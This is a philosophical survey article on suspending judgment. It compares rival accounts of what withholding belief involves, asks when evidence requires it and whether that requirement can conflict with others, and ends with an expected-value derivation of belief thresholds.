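# Suspension of judgment and epistemic conflict: when withholding belief is required and what that requirement clashes with

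## Belief, disbelief and the option of withholding judgment

Suspension of judgment, or "withholding" judgment, is the neutral response of a person who considers whether something is true and ends up neither believing nor disbelieving it. Epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and justified belief, usually counts it as one of three possible responses to a question. *The Case for Epistemic Options* (Jackson 2026) describes a juror in a murder case. An eyewitness places the defendant at the scene, but his story has shifted between interviews and there is evidence of investigative pressure. The defendant's DNA is present, though a prior relationship would explain it, and another suspect has a plausible motive. The juror might believe that the defendant is guilty. She might disbelieve it, which on the usual understanding means believing that the defendant is not guilty.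 Or she might find the evidence inconclusive and suspend judgment, in which case she can still vote to acquit without believing that the defendant is innocent.

Belief, disbelief and suspension are all-or-nothing doxastic attitudes, or stances on whether something is true. Most philosophers also recognize credences, which are degrees of confidence from 0 to 1. A juror who suspends judgment may still think guilt slightly more likely than innocence.

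Someone can lack both belief and disbelief without suspending judgment. McGrath points out in *Being Neutral* that rocks have no beliefs, yet they are not neutral on anything. People who have never encountered a question are not neutral on it either. In *Suspended Judgment*, Friedman (2013) gives the example of cavemen, who had no opinion about whether the Large Hadron Collider would find the Higgs boson. It would be odd to say that they had suspended judgment about it, since they could not grasp the proposition. Friedman adds other examples in which people can grasp the proposition. Most of her readers could understand the claim that Charles de Gaulle took a walk along the Seine on July 24, 1967, but before she raised it they neither believed it, disbelieved it, nor suspended judgment about it.

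Perhaps those readers would have been undecided if anyone had asked them. Wagner (2024), in *Committing to Indecision*, replies that a disposition to be undecided is not yet indecision. Her character Satsuki knows that Saturn has several moons but has never thought about how many. Satsuki would be undecided if she considered the question, as the juror has considered hers, but until then she has no belief on the matter. Philosophers disagree about what else suspension involves, and whether it is a distinctive attitude, a belief about one's own position or something one does.

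### What the evidence justifies

According to evidentialism, the juror's evidence alone determines which of the three attitudes she should have. In the classic statement of the view, *Evidentialism*, Feldman and Conee (1985) hold that an attitude toward a proposition is justified for a person at a given time if and only if it fits the evidence the person has then. They give an example of each attitude. Someone looking at a lush lawn in daylight has evidence that fits believing that there is something green ahead. The taste of sugar fits disbelieving that sugar is sour. Suspension is the fitting attitude toward the proposition that the number of ducks in the world is even, because our evidence makes an odd number just as likely.

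Evidentialism concerns the evidence a person has, however they came by it. Feldman and Conee discuss an example from Hilary Kornblith, in which a vain young physicist is so absorbed in his own success that he does not hear a colleague's devastating objection to his theory. Kornblith thinks the physicist's belief in the theory is now unjustified. Feldman and Conee disagree. They argue that if he has no idea that anyone is objecting, his evidence has not changed, and neither has the justification of his belief. He may be a poor inquirer, but that is a criticism of him rather than of his belief. This separation of judging a belief from judging the conduct that led to it is one of the more contestable parts of evidentialism, and it matters a good deal once the value of further inquiry is considered. Evidentialism itself remains disputed. In *Must Beliefs and Evidence Agree?* (2026), Stapleford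 and Jackson both give evidence priority but differ over how much latitude it leaves the believer.

### Requirements, permissions and prohibitions

Feldman and Conee accept claims about what a person epistemically ought to believe. Some are requirements, such as that someone with overwhelming perceptual evidence that the lights are on ought to believe that they are. Others are prohibitions, such as that a paranoid man with no evidence that anyone is spying on him ought not to believe that someone is. Neither kind of claim assumes that people can control what they believe. If the man's belief comes from a desire he cannot control, he deserves no blame for it, but the belief is still bad by the standard of evidence.

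A permission is weaker than a requirement because it leaves at least one alternative open. Jackson thinks that the juror's evidence is complex and mixed enough that she may rationally believe in the defendant's guilt, disbelieve it or withhold judgment. As Jackson acknowledges, most philosophers reject such "epistemic options". Feldman and Conee rule them out by equating an attitude's being justified with its being obligatory.

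Whether suspension is required or only permitted affects whether it can conflict with anything. If the juror may either suspend or believe, she faces no conflict. Even if one principle permits her to suspend while another requires her to believe, she can satisfy both by believing. A conflict arises only when something requires her to suspend and something else requires her not to.

It also matters whether a requirement is epistemic or prudential. Feldman and Conee borrow from John Heil the case of Sally, who has fairly good evidence that her husband is seeing another woman. She foresees that believing it would lead her to behave in ways that end the marriage, and she would be better off if the marriage lasted. She therefore ought epistemically to believe it, but prudentially ought not to. Feldman and Conee think the case doesn't count against evidentialism, and they seem right about that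 much. Sally cannot meet both requirements, but only the epistemic one concerns what her evidence supports.

Some requirements deal with how a person's attitudes fit together, whatever the evidence may be, and philosophers read these in two ways. Kiesewetter and Worsnip, in *Structural Rationality*, discuss Ali, who believes that he is Superman and that Superman can fly. Suppose that rationality has something to say about whether he should draw the conclusion that he can fly. Let B stand for his having the two beliefs, C for his believing the conclusion, and R for "rationality requires that". Then there are two candidates:

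- Narrow scope: if B, then R(C). Since Ali has the two beliefs, he must believe that he can fly.
- Wide scope: R(if B, then C). Ali must avoid holding the two beliefs without the conclusion, and he can do so by giving up the belief that he is Superman.

On the narrow reading, Ali faces conflicting requirements. The narrow-scope rule requires him to believe that he can fly, but he should not believe this if his evidence is like other people's. On the wide reading, the conflict disappears because he can meet both requirements by dropping the foolish belief he started with. Apparent conflicts involving suspension often have the same form. Suppose the juror believes the defendant is guilty and also believes that her evidence does not adequately support this. A narrow-scope rule would require her, given her view of the evidence, to stop believing that the defendant is guilty. A wide-scope rule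 forbids only the combination of beliefs, so she could also comply by revising her view of the evidence. Which belief she should revise would then depend on what the evidence really supports.

### At least one, at most one, exactly one

In *A puzzle about withholding*, Turri (2012) gives the name "Optimism" to the claim that, for any body of evidence and any proposition, the evidence, all things considered, justifies at least one of belief, disbelief and withholding. Much of Optimism's appeal comes from including withholding as an option. Evidence that is strong enough in one direction justifies belief or disbelief. When the evidence is too thin or evenly balanced, withholding seems to be the fitting response, and it is hard at first to see what other kind of evidence there could be.

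Turri distinguishes Optimism from "Singularity", the claim that a body of evidence justifies at most one attitude toward a proposition. Together they amount to "Uniqueness", the claim that it justifies exactly one. Either Optimism or Singularity could be true without the other. If Jackson is right about the murder trial, Singularity is false, but the case doesn't count against Optimism, because the juror has three good responses available. A body of evidence that justified no response would make Optimism false, but Singularity could still be true.

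Philosophers use "uniqueness" in substantively different ways. In *Plausible Permissivism*, "Attitudinal Uniqueness" is the claim that evidence justifies at most one of the three attitudes. This allows that a person's evidence might justify none of them, a possibility that only Optimism rules out.

### Dilemmas and impasses

The standard model for such a predicament comes from ethics. In Sophie's Choice, a mother must choose which of her two children will live, and if she refuses, both will die. She has an obligation to protect each child, but whatever she does, she will fail to meet at least one of these obligations.

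Turri defines an epistemic dilemma, by analogy with a moral one, as a situation in which a person should adopt two incompatible attitudes toward the same proposition. A juror would be in a dilemma if epistemic norms required her both to believe that the defendant is guilty and to suspend judgment about it. In an epistemic impasse, a person should not believe, disbelieve or withhold judgment, but she cannot avoid doing one of the three. Other philosophers also call this second predicament a dilemma. Wagner (2021), in *Epistemic Dilemma and Epistemic Conflict*, treats the impasse as a special case of dilemma. Her broader usage is convenient, and under it an epistemic dilemma arises when epistemic principles either require incompatible responses or forbid every response.

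The two forms are closely related. If a requirement to believe also prohibits everything that excludes believing, then a person under incompatible requirements is forbidden every option. But every option might also be forbidden on separate grounds, without any principle requiring one of them. Expert advice seems to have this effect in a case that Turri presents as an unsolved puzzle, where a group of mathematicians unanimously advise against withholding judgment and say nothing else.

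If Uniqueness holds and evidence alone decides which attitudes are proper, neither predicament is possible. Singularity rules out evidence that equally supports two incompatible attitudes, and Optimism rules out evidence that supports none. So anyone who believes in epistemic dilemmas has to reject at least one assumption, such as Optimism, the assumption that only evidence counts, or the assumption that a person who has considered a question must take one of the three attitudes toward it.

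That last assumption needs care because it rules out refusing to choose, as the threat to both children does in Sophie's case. Wagner asks why a person who finds belief, disbelief and a neutral attitude all forbidden should not simply have no attitude at all. An argument for an impasse must show that having no attitude would also be a mistake.

### Being in a dilemma and being conflicted

Much of the talk of people being "trapped" in dilemmas, Wagner argues, mixes up two things. One is a fact about the norms and the evidence: given what this person has to go on, no response is in order. The other is a state of mind, the struggle of someone who badly wants an answer and cannot get one. She keeps the word "dilemma" for the first and calls the second epistemic conflict. A person is in epistemic conflict about whether something is true, given her present evidence, if and only if

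1. she is strongly motivated to answer the question,
2. she finds herself unable to answer it on the basis of that evidence, and
3. she does not expect her evidence to improve.

The third condition separates epistemic conflict from ordinary inquiry. In her 2024 paper, Wagner describes a juror, Jane, who has heard the first of four eyewitnesses and withholds judgment until she has heard the rest. Jane may care a great deal about the answer, but she is not in epistemic conflict because she expects more evidence. A juror would be in conflict if she had heard all the evidence and still could not tell what the answer was, but wanted very much to know.

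Epistemic dilemmas and epistemic conflict can each occur without the other. A person may be in a dilemma but feel no struggle, because she misjudges her evidence and thinks she can answer the question. Wagner's example of conflict without a dilemma is Carl, a hospital worker with symptoms that could indicate COVID-19, who needs to know whether to go to work or isolate. He took the last available test, but the sample was contaminated or lost, so he will never learn the result. The epistemic norms do not clash in his case. He has too little evidence either way, so he should be neutral and take precautions in case he is infected. But he goes back and forth, searching for some clue he has missed, and it takes him real effort to set the question aside. An ideal reasoner would be in epistemic conflict only if it faced a dilemma, because no failing of its own could keep it from an answer.

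Carl eventually deals with his conflict by suspending judgment. He gives up the aim of answering the question, so the first condition no longer holds. Wagner thinks that suspension can bring the same relief to someone in a real dilemma, such as a student who knows that one of her ten test answers is wrong but cannot tell which. But if the norms forbade her to suspend judgment beforehand, they still forbid it after she feels relieved.

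"Conflict between requirements" will therefore mean normative conflict, in which a person cannot meet all the requirements that apply to her, whether or not this troubles her. Carl's distress is not evidence of such a conflict, because he has an acceptable response available throughout and just finds it hard to adopt.

A thinker can seemingly always decline to take sides, whereas Sophie in *Sophie's Choice* has no neutral option that would spare both children. In 1994, Earl Conee argued against the possibility of epistemic dilemmas, holding that merely lacking reason to accept or deny a proposition is itself a reason to withhold judgment about it. If he is right, suspending judgment becomes justified as soon as belief and disbelief stop being justified, so a person can always comply with the norms. It is then unclear how a requirement to suspend judgment could ever conflict with anything.

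## What state a person is in when suspending judgment

Conee's argument that a thinker can always withhold judgment depends on what withholding involves. If withholding is just having no belief either way, anyone who gives up an unjustified belief without adopting its opposite has already withheld judgment. If it requires something more, lacking reason to accept or deny a proposition may not be reason enough to withhold judgment about it.

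### Non-belief with a condition added

The simplest account defines suspending judgment as non-belief plus a further condition. Without that condition, rocks, cavemen and readers who had never thought about de Gaulle's walk would all count as suspending judgment. The condition is usually that the person has considered the question. Guilielmo, in *Suspended Judgement Rebooted*, counts Conee and Feldman among the many philosophers who accept this definition.

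Friedman objected in 2013 that considering a question and having no belief either way is not enough for suspending judgment, because someone can consider the question too briefly or stop for an irrelevant reason. McGrath's *Is Suspension of Judgment a Question-Directed Attitude?* gives an example in which a man starts thinking about a question for the first time and suddenly faints. He meets both conditions, but he does not seem to have got far enough to suspend judgment.

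In *Suspending is Believing*, Raleigh reviews Friedman's arguments and explains that other conditions have similar problems. Deliberately refraining from belief is not enough for suspension, because someone might do so to avoid a panic attack that thinking about the matter would cause, and she would then have no opinion rather than a neutral one. Lacking belief for epistemic reasons is not necessary, because people can forget their reasons and stay agnostic. Even considering the question may be unnecessary, since neurosurgery could in principle leave a person agnostic about something she had never thought about.

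Guilielmo thinks the account can be repaired. On his version, examining the question must be the proximate cause of the non-belief, which appears as an inability to make a judgment in the circumstances. The man who faints presumably no longer counts as suspending judgment, because the faint left him without a belief. Guilielmo's own examples are a pedestrian who can't tell whether an approaching car will stop and a football fan waiting for a penalty kick. They seem only to have failed to reach a view, without making any decision or commitment, and this is the best evidence for his account.

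Guilielmo's argument from Pascal's wager is weaker. Pascal offers only two bets, for or against God, and Guilielmo infers from this that an agnostic is essentially an unbeliever, like an atheist. But a juror who suspends judgment also has only two votes to choose from, so a choice between two actions doesn't limit a person to two states of mind.

If suspension is only non-belief, a requirement to suspend judgment about a defendant's guilt only prohibits the juror from believing or disbelieving that the defendant is guilty. Once she has examined the question and can't settle it, she has nothing more to do to meet the requirement. Raleigh imagines a simple creature that believes a claim when its evidence for the claim is strong, disbelieves it when the evidence is strongly against it, and otherwise does nothing. He grants that doing nothing is a rational response to weak evidence. He objects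 that the creature has no neutral opinion, but it is not obvious that it needs one.

The account also makes it hard to construct an epistemic impasse, in which belief, disbelief and suspension are all forbidden. Someone who has considered a question and neither believes nor disbelieves an answer is already suspending judgment, or very nearly so. An impasse would therefore require a norm against lacking both belief and disbelief, in addition to the norms against having either, and weak evidence could hardly be the source of such a norm.

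### An attitude toward a question

Friedman (2017), in *Why Suspend Judging?*, treats suspension as an attitude in its own right and asks why anyone should adopt it. Weak evidence, the reason people tend to give, shows only that they shouldn't believe. If suspending takes more than not believing, they need a further reason to suspend.

Friedman's own answer is that people suspend judgment in order to find things out. She begins by noting that in English a person suspends judgment about *whether* it will rain, or about who broke the vase, but never *that* it will rain. Friedman (2024), in *Suspension of judgment is a question-directed attitude*, adds an argument about concepts. A person who has never heard of sulfur cannot have any attitude toward the proposition that the earth's core is made of sulfur, but can still suspend judgment about what the core is made of. So the person's attitude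 seems to be directed at the question itself rather than at all its possible answers.

McGrath accepts that people suspend on questions, but he points out that this settles little. Knowing who won an election is also a relation to a question, and it can be explained as knowing a proposition that answers the question. He and Friedman disagree about whether suspension is inquisitive. Friedman compares it to curiosity, which involves an interest in the answer, and contrasts it with merely understanding a question, which doesn't.

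In 2017 she claimed that one is inquiring into a question if and only if one is suspended on it. "Inquiring" here refers to a state of mind. A detective who picks up items at a crime scene to find out who committed the crime is inquiring, while a trash collector who picks up the same items isn't. The detective is still inquiring after she goes home, as long as she still aims to answer the question.

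One half of the thesis is that inquiring involves suspending judgment. Friedman argues for this from the oddity of wondering what time a lecture starts while knowing that it starts at noon. If wondering includes suspending, this person both believes an answer and suspends on the question, which is much like having contradictory beliefs. Masny (2020), in *Friedman on suspended judgment*, doubts that explaining the oddity requires a second attitude within wondering. It is also incoherent to intend to run a marathon in under an hour while knowing that the world record is over two hours, and no one would explain that incoherence by saying that the intention includes a further attitude.

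McGrath's counterexample to Friedman's view is a baseball umpire who has just seen a pitch and is trying to call it a ball or a strike. He is inquiring, but he wants to judge immediately and isn't holding off. Her view implies that he is suspending judgment until he makes the call. In 2024 Friedman accepts the same verdict about the man who faints while wondering, and withdraws what she said about such cases in 2013. She now places suspension near the start of inquiry, after a short stage in which a person takes in the question, searches their memory and finds no answer.

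The other half, that suspending involves inquiring, faces more serious counterexamples. Masny reports that Friedman defends it on the grounds that suspending and inquiring sometimes become inappropriate together. Once a person realizes that Thomas Jefferson had no Ferrari, she should neither inquire into nor suspend judgment about what color it was. But people often seem to suspend judgment without aiming to find out the answer. Raleigh mentions agnostics who think that no human being could ever establish whether God exists. He also mentions the question whether the universe began ten minutes ago, with fake fossils and memories. McGrath imagines someone who, while waiting for decisive evidence, makes himself incurious for fear of judging too soon.

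Friedman replies that a person who has lost all interest in a question is no longer suspending judgment on it. He is in what she calls the null state, in which he neither believes an answer nor has any attitude toward the question. She thinks keeping up an attitude toward a question one doesn't care about would be a pointless burden. Even a mild interest is enough for suspension, so a weary agnostic who would still like to know whether God exists can count as suspending.

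Raleigh objects that if being open to new information is enough for an inquiring state of mind, then people who already know the answer are in that state too, since they should also respond to surprising evidence against what they believe. Friedman's later emphasis on interest partly answers this objection, but it also gives "inquiring" a much weaker meaning than it seemed to have in 2017.

Friedman finds support for the connection between suspending judgment and inquiry in the history of scepticism. Sextus Empiricus, the main source on ancient Pyrrhonian scepticism, says that some schools think they have discovered the truth, others say that it cannot be grasped, and the sceptics "are still investigating". Descartes opens the *Meditations* by suspending judgment about whatever he intends to examine. Freitag and Zinke (2026) argue instead that Pyrrhonian and Cartesian scepticism require only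 refraining from belief and disbelief. The passages Friedman cites are compatible with this reading, because a sceptic might both suspend judgment and investigate without one being part of the other.

On Friedman's account, someone required to suspend judgment must keep the question open and take some interest in the answer. McGrath argues in *Being Neutral* that if suspending means having a goal, then whether it is justified should depend partly on how valuable the answer would be and how feasible it is to get, neither of which is a fact about how strong the person's present evidence is. If balanced evidence obliges people to suspend, as Feldman and Conee hold, then on Friedman's account anyone who has considered their duck example would have to be interested in whether the number of ducks is even. Balanced evidence surely can't oblige anyone to be interested in that. If Friedman is right,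 requirements to suspend would be much rarer than evidentialists suppose, though prohibitions on belief would be as common as ever.

### Believing an answer while suspending on the question

Friedman denies that suspension requires non-belief. People have contradictory beliefs, usually without noticing, because no one checks everything she believes against everything else. If a person can believe both that Rover broke the vase and that he didn't, Friedman sees no reason why she couldn't believe that he did while suspending judgment on whether he did, though this would be a defective state.

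Raleigh rejects this. He holds that a person who unconsciously believes something has not suspended judgment about it, however sincerely she says that she is keeping an open mind. In *A Higher-Order Credal Account of Suspension (and Other Doxastic Attitudes)*, Brössel and Eder use this incompatibility to argue against any view on which suspension is a separate kind of attitude. A person who believes something may or may not also desire it. If suspension were as distinct from belief as desire is, it should combine with belief just as freely. Friedman can answer that a person can believe something and suspend judgment about it at once, although not rationally, but she then has to explain why the combination is irrational.

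Whoever is right about the psychology, it does not by itself create a conflict between requirements. A juror might believe that the defendant is guilty while also suspending judgment on whether he is, simply because she has overlooked something. Having both attitudes does not mean she is required to have both. Her evidence may support only one, in which case she ought to give up the other.

Suppose, though, that she really is required to have both. If they can coexist, she can meet both requirements by believing and suspending at once. To get a conflict we need a third requirement, which forbids the combination. Let B stand for her believing that the defendant is guilty and S for her suspending on whether he is, with R again for "rationality requires that":

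- R(B)
- R(S)
- R(not both B and S)

The juror can meet any two of these requirements but not all three. The third is a wide-scope requirement, and Friedman's remark that combining belief with suspension is defective gives some reason to accept it. If Raleigh is right that a believer can't be suspending, the first two conflict even without the third. Either way, the first two need separate arguments about what the juror is required to do, and the existence of confused jurors doesn't establish either requirement.

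### A belief about one's own position

Raleigh thinks that Friedman has left out the very thing that makes suspension answerable to evidence. Evidence indicates how things are, so it bears on states that take a stand on how things are. Hoping for rain or imagining it takes no such stand, and evidence about the weather doesn't make either of them epistemically justified. If suspension were equally uncommitted, it would be a mystery why weak evidence should justify it. His solution is that suspending on whether something is true includes a belief about one's own position. He sets three conditions:

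1. The person believes that she cannot yet tell, on her evidence, whether it is true.
2. She neither believes nor disbelieves it.
3. Her belief that she cannot tell is her reason for this neutrality.

The third condition excludes accidental neutrality. If the thought that she can't tell gives her such a bad headache that she forgets the question, she has become neutral because of the thought, but not for the reason it provides.

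Raleigh's account explains why weak evidence can justify suspension, and it allows for agnostics who have given up on ever finding an answer. It also implies that no one could suspend judgment about everything she considers while believing nothing, which some people think the Pyrrhonian sceptics recommended. Raleigh accepts this, and he also accepts that small children and animals may be incapable of suspending judgment. He says it would sound strange to call his dog agnostic.

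The hardest case for Raleigh is McGrath's obedient juror. The judge tells her to suspend judgment until she has heard all the evidence, and she does. She need not have formed any view about how good her evidence is so far. Raleigh could reply that she must at least think she can't tell yet whether the defendant is guilty. But perhaps she thinks she could tell, and waits only because the judge said so.

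Masny's account also includes a belief about oneself, but a more modest one. He builds on Sean Crawford's account, on which a person suspends judgment if and only if she neither believes nor disbelieves something and believes that this is so. Masny argues that these conditions are not enough, using the case of Ada, whose flight is due to leave in five minutes. She correctly believes that she has no belief about whether it will be delayed. She then hears an official announcement that the plane needs an hour of repairs, but still forms no belief about the delay and says that she suspends judgment. Something has gone wrong, but Crawford's two conditions don't explain what, because we are all aware of having no belief about many things, such as the height of the world's tallest tree, without being under any pressure to settle them.

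Masny therefore adds a third condition, that the person intends to judge one way or the other. Ada's failure to respond to the announcement would then be a failure to carry out her intention. Masny admits that other explanations are possible, including the evidentialist one that anyone with an attitude toward a proposition ought to have the attitude her evidence supports. The third condition also creates a problem with questions that a person believes are unanswerable. Masny thinks it is inappropriate to suspend judgment on them, just as it would be inappropriate to intend to jump across the English Channel. But people who think a question can't be answered are often the first examples of agnostics that come to mind.

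So a requirement to suspend judgment demands rather different things on the two accounts. On Raleigh's, the juror has to believe that she can't yet tell whether the defendant is guilty, and stay neutral for that reason. Her evidence might well require this, but it would have to include evidence about her own abilities as well as about the crime. On Masny's, she must also intend to reach a verdict of her own. Someone who considers the case out of idle curiosity and finds the evidence balanced seems to have no obligation to form that intention.

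### Degrees of confidence and ways of reasoning

Brössel and Eder hold that suspending judgment involves both a person's credences (her degrees of confidence) and her view of how she ought to reason. They reject the simpler view that it is only a matter of being neither very confident nor very doubtful, partly because that view has trouble with cases where a person suspends on many propositions at once.

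They compare her to someone deciding which experts to trust. She has several reasoning strategies, each of which assigns a credence to a hypothesis in light of her evidence, and she gives each strategy a weight according to how accurate it has been. The weights add up to 1. Her overall credence in a hypothesis H, given her evidence E, is the weighted average

Cr(H) = w₁ × RS₁(H | E) + w₂ × RS₂(H | E) + …

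where RS₁ is the first strategy, w₁ is its weight, and so on. Now fix a threshold for high credence, say 0.9, so that a low credence is 0.1 or less. She believes H if every strategy to which she gives any weight assigns it a high credence, and disbelieves H if every one of them assigns it a low credence. There are two ways to suspend:

- In strong suspension, all of these strategies assign a middling credence.
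- In weak suspension, some assign a high credence and others a low one.

A person considering a fair coin toss illustrates strong suspension. Every sensible way of reasoning gives heads a credence of 0.5, and she has no doubt that this is right. An unproved mathematical conjecture illustrates weak suspension. She takes the conjecture to be either provable or refutable, so she knows that the proper credence is either 1 or 0, but she can't tell which. If she gives equal weight to a strategy that assigns 1 and a strategy that assigns 0, her overall credence is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. This is the same credence as for the coin, but here she is certain that it is not the one she ought to have.

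This distinction is attractive, but some of McGrath's objections to the simple credence view seem to apply to it too. Someone may have a leftover credence of 0.4, for no good reason, that his neighbor's middle name is Alfred. He isn't investigating the matter and doesn't care about it. McGrath doubts that he is suspending judgment, and the case would change little if all his ways of reasoning agreed on 0.4. People can also suspend judgment without having any credence. A student who has just opened a neuroscience textbook might think it silly to have any degree of confidence about a debate in the field before reading the chapter.

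The main appeal of Brössel and Eder's account is that it needs no separate rules for when suspending judgment is required. The standards for rational credence and for comparing strategies already determine when a person should be in either state. Both states are incompatible with belief by definition, so no one could satisfy a requirement to believe and a requirement to suspend at the same time.

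Brössel and Eder also describe doubtful belief, which is neither belief nor suspension in their sense. A person has a doubtful belief if some of her strategies assign a high credence and the rest a middling one. Someone forbidden to believe, disbelieve or suspend might still be permitted to believe doubtfully, so an argument for an impasse would have to show that doubtful belief is forbidden too.

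### Putting off judgment, omitting it and being unsure

McGrath suspects that philosophers have been using one name for several things. In *Being Neutral* he separates three:

- **Putting off judgment.** A person omits forming a belief by judgment because she aims to do it later and not before, or when and only when some condition holds that she doesn't yet think holds. This is what he calls suspension.
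- **Intentionally omitting judgment.** She deliberately does not form a belief by judgment, whether or not she plans to come back to the question. He calls this refraining.
- **Having intermediate confidence.** She is too confident of something to disbelieve it, and not confident enough to believe it. He calls this agnosticism.

Putting off judgment involves refraining from it, just as a child who saves her cake for later is intentionally not eating it now. But you can refrain from judgment without putting it off. If a friend asks a question that bores you, you may decide that you don't know and drop the question, with no plan to judge it later.

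Intermediate confidence is separable from both. McGrath imagines that you are reading the only record of whether a political leader ordered a prisoner's torture, and that an official will destroy it in a few minutes. The document makes it about 50 percent likely that the leader gave the order. You have good reason to be unsure, but no reason to put off judgment, since you will never be in a better position to judge. The neuroscience student, by contrast, puts off judgment until he has read the chapter, and may have no degree of confidence in the meantime.

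Of the three, McGrath counts only intermediate confidence as a doxastic attitude, and he thinks evidentialists can keep their view by applying it to intermediate confidence. He also uses it to answer Friedman's question about the point of being neutral. Someone who is unsure whether there are any supernatural beings, and knows that God would be one, can't rationally believe that God exists. Merely having no attitude toward supernatural beings wouldn't constrain her in this way. Intermediate confidence comes in degrees, so it can reflect evidence that slightly favors one candidate in an election over another.

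This answer shows what intermediate confidence is useful for, but it doesn't show that a person with weak evidence is obliged to have it. The neuroscience student doesn't seem to be making a mistake.

A "requirement to suspend" could be any of three requirements. If it is a requirement to have intermediate confidence, it competes directly with a requirement to believe, because the same evidence would have to support both. A requirement to put off judgment is more like a requirement to act. McGrath thinks that a person could sensibly put off judgment for a reward of $1,000, but that no one can believe something for that reason. Future evidence can also be a reason to wait without being a reason to be less confident now. A requirement to put off judgment can still conflict with a requirement to believe, since a person who is putting off a belief doesn't yet have it. But the conflict would be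 between what the evidence supports and what it is wise to do about a question, and an evidentialist might reasonably say that only what the evidence supports concerns her.

### Committing to one's own indecision

Wagner agrees that several different things are called suspension, but thinks they all begin from indecision, except for one that imitates it. A person is undecided about a question if she has taken it up, still regards at least two answers as possible, and has not settled on one. Being undecided requires no reason or commitment, and Wagner thinks a person suspends judgment by committing to her indecision.

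Wagner contrasts two people who have asked what, if anything, happened before the Big Bang. Uriah, an amateur astronomer, has read about several theories online, finds none convincing, and keeps looking. He is merely undecided. Agnes, a physicist in her late seventies, has worked on the question for decades and concluded that science will never answer it. She treats her indecision as the outcome of her inquiry and stops, which Wagner calls agnostic suspension. This account directly contradicts Friedman's thesis, because Uriah is inquiring without having suspended judgment, while Agnes has suspended judgment and is no longer inquiring.

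Jane, the juror who waits for the remaining eyewitnesses, suspends judgment in a second way, which Wagner calls precautionary. She keeps the question open by committing to stay undecided until a certain condition is met. This is close to what McGrath means by putting off judgment.

The pedestrian in Guilielmo's example is probably the most difficult case for Wagner. He can't tell whether the car will stop, and he seems to suspend judgment without committing to anything. Wagner could call him merely undecided, but then much of what people ordinarily call suspending judgment wouldn't count as suspension. Wagner's description of Agnes is also a little strained. As Guilielmo observes, "I don't know" reports where a person stands and doesn't settle the question. Agnes has settled whether to keep looking for an answer, but not what happened before the Big Bang.

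Brössel and Eder object that if suspension is an act, we can't use the standards for rational belief to judge when it is rational. Wagner responds by assessing indecision and the ending of inquiry separately. Agnes's indecision is justified if she lacks sufficient evidence for any of the answers. Whether she should also end her inquiry depends, for example, on how much is at stake and whether more work would be fruitless. So a requirement to suspend agnostically would combine the prohibitions on belief and disbelief with a requirement to stop inquiring, and weak evidence alone supports only the prohibitions.

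Wagner's third kind of suspension, which she calls hypothetical suspension, is compatible with belief. Luke, a lay judge, has heard a recording in which the defendant incriminates herself. The recording turns out to have been obtained illegally, so he may not use it in deciding whether she is guilty. He has good reason to think the recording is genuine, and it would be odd for a rule of evidence to require him to stop believing what he heard. He only has to reason about her guilt *as if* he were undecided about what is on the tape. Flamini's suspended acceptance is also compatible with belief. Philosophers often use "acceptance" to mean treating something as a premise in one's reasoning, and a person can decline to do that with something she believes.

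If the law requires Luke to suspend judgment about the recording in this sense, and his evidence requires him to believe that it is genuine, he can do both. Unlike the juror who believes and suspends in Friedman's sense, he isn't irrational, because he can believe the recording is genuine without allowing himself to reason from that belief.

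## When evidence calls for suspension and when it calls for belief

A rational person can believe something while suspending judgment in the way the law asks of Luke, but not while suspending judgment in the ordinary sense. It therefore matters whether the evidence requires suspension or belief. The standard rule is to believe something if the evidence for it is strong enough, disbelieve it if the evidence against it is strong enough, and otherwise suspend judgment.

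The debate over how strong evidence must be to justify belief goes back to 1877, when the English mathematician W. K. Clifford wrote that it is "wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone to believe anything upon insufficient evidence". The American philosopher William James replied in *The Will to Believe* (1896) that thinkers have two aims, to believe truths and to avoid errors, and that these can conflict. As Skipper explains in *Belief Gambles in Epistemic Decision Theory*, believing everything, however improbable, would be the best way to gain true beliefs but the worst way to avoid false ones, and believing nothing would have the opposite effect. James thought that Clifford's rule gives more weight to avoiding error than to gaining truth. He argued that reason alone doesn't compel anyone to weigh the aims that way, and left the choice to our "passional nature".

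### Deriving a threshold

Suppose that a true belief is worth R, a false belief costs W, and suspending judgment scores 0. Disbelieving something is the same as believing its negation, so a correct disbelief is also worth R and a mistaken one also costs W. If p has probability x on a person's evidence, the expected values of her three options are:

- believing p: xR − (1 − x)W
- disbelieving p: (1 − x)R − xW
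- suspending judgment: 0

Believing beats suspending when xR is greater than (1 − x)W, that is, when x is greater than W/(R + W). Disbelieving beats suspending when x is less than R/(R + W). Dorst's *Lockeans Maximize Expected Accuracy* derives the same threshold for belief and compares believing to taking a bet, which is worth taking only if the possible gain is likely enough to justify the possible loss. With R = 1 and W = 2, the threshold for belief is 2/3.

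A more cautious person might set R = 1 and W = 9. She should then believe p only if its probability is above 9/10, and disbelieve it only if its probability is below 1/10.

| Probability of p | Believing | Disbelieving | Suspending | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5 | 0.05 − 8.55 = −8.5 | 0 | Believe |
| 0.6 | 0.6 − 3.6 = −3 | 0.4 − 5.4 = −5 | 0 | Suspend |
| 0.05 | 0.05 − 8.55 = −8.5 | 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5 | 0 | Disbelieve |

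A juror with these values who thinks guilt is 60 percent likely should still suspend judgment. As long as W is greater than R, the threshold for belief is above one half and the threshold for disbelief is below it, so the regions for belief, suspension and disbelief never overlap. At a probability of exactly 0.9, believing and suspending both score 0, and she may do either. The rule never requires both belief and suspension at the same probability, so it can't produce a conflict by itself.

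### If error matters no more than truth

The middle region depends on W being greater than R. If they are equal, both thresholds are 0.5, and the region shrinks to the single point at which all three options score 0. Someone about to toss a fair coin could then believe it will land heads and do no worse, in expectation, than if she suspended judgment.

If W is less than R, suspending is never the best option. With R = 2 and W = 1, believing beats suspending when the probability is above 1/3, and disbelieving beats it when the probability is below 2/3. Between 1/3 and 2/3, both are better than suspending. This still creates no conflict, because the more probable answer has the higher expected value. At a probability of 0.6, believing has an expected value of 0.8 and disbelieving 0.2. At 0.5 they tie, and a person may choose either.

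If nothing stops a person from believing both p and its negation, they can hold a pair of beliefs that is always worth R − W, because one must be true and the other false. *Jamesian epistemology formalised* (2015) states the consequence in terms of dominance, where one option does better than another in every possible case. Believing both dominates suspending on both if R is greater than W, and the reverse holds if W is greater than R.

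Dorst argues that W must be greater than R. Nobody should believe both that a fair coin will land heads and that it will land tails, but someone who cared more about truth than about error would do better to believe both than to believe neither. The argument seems right, but it assumes that people should suspend judgment about the coin, so it can't explain why they should.

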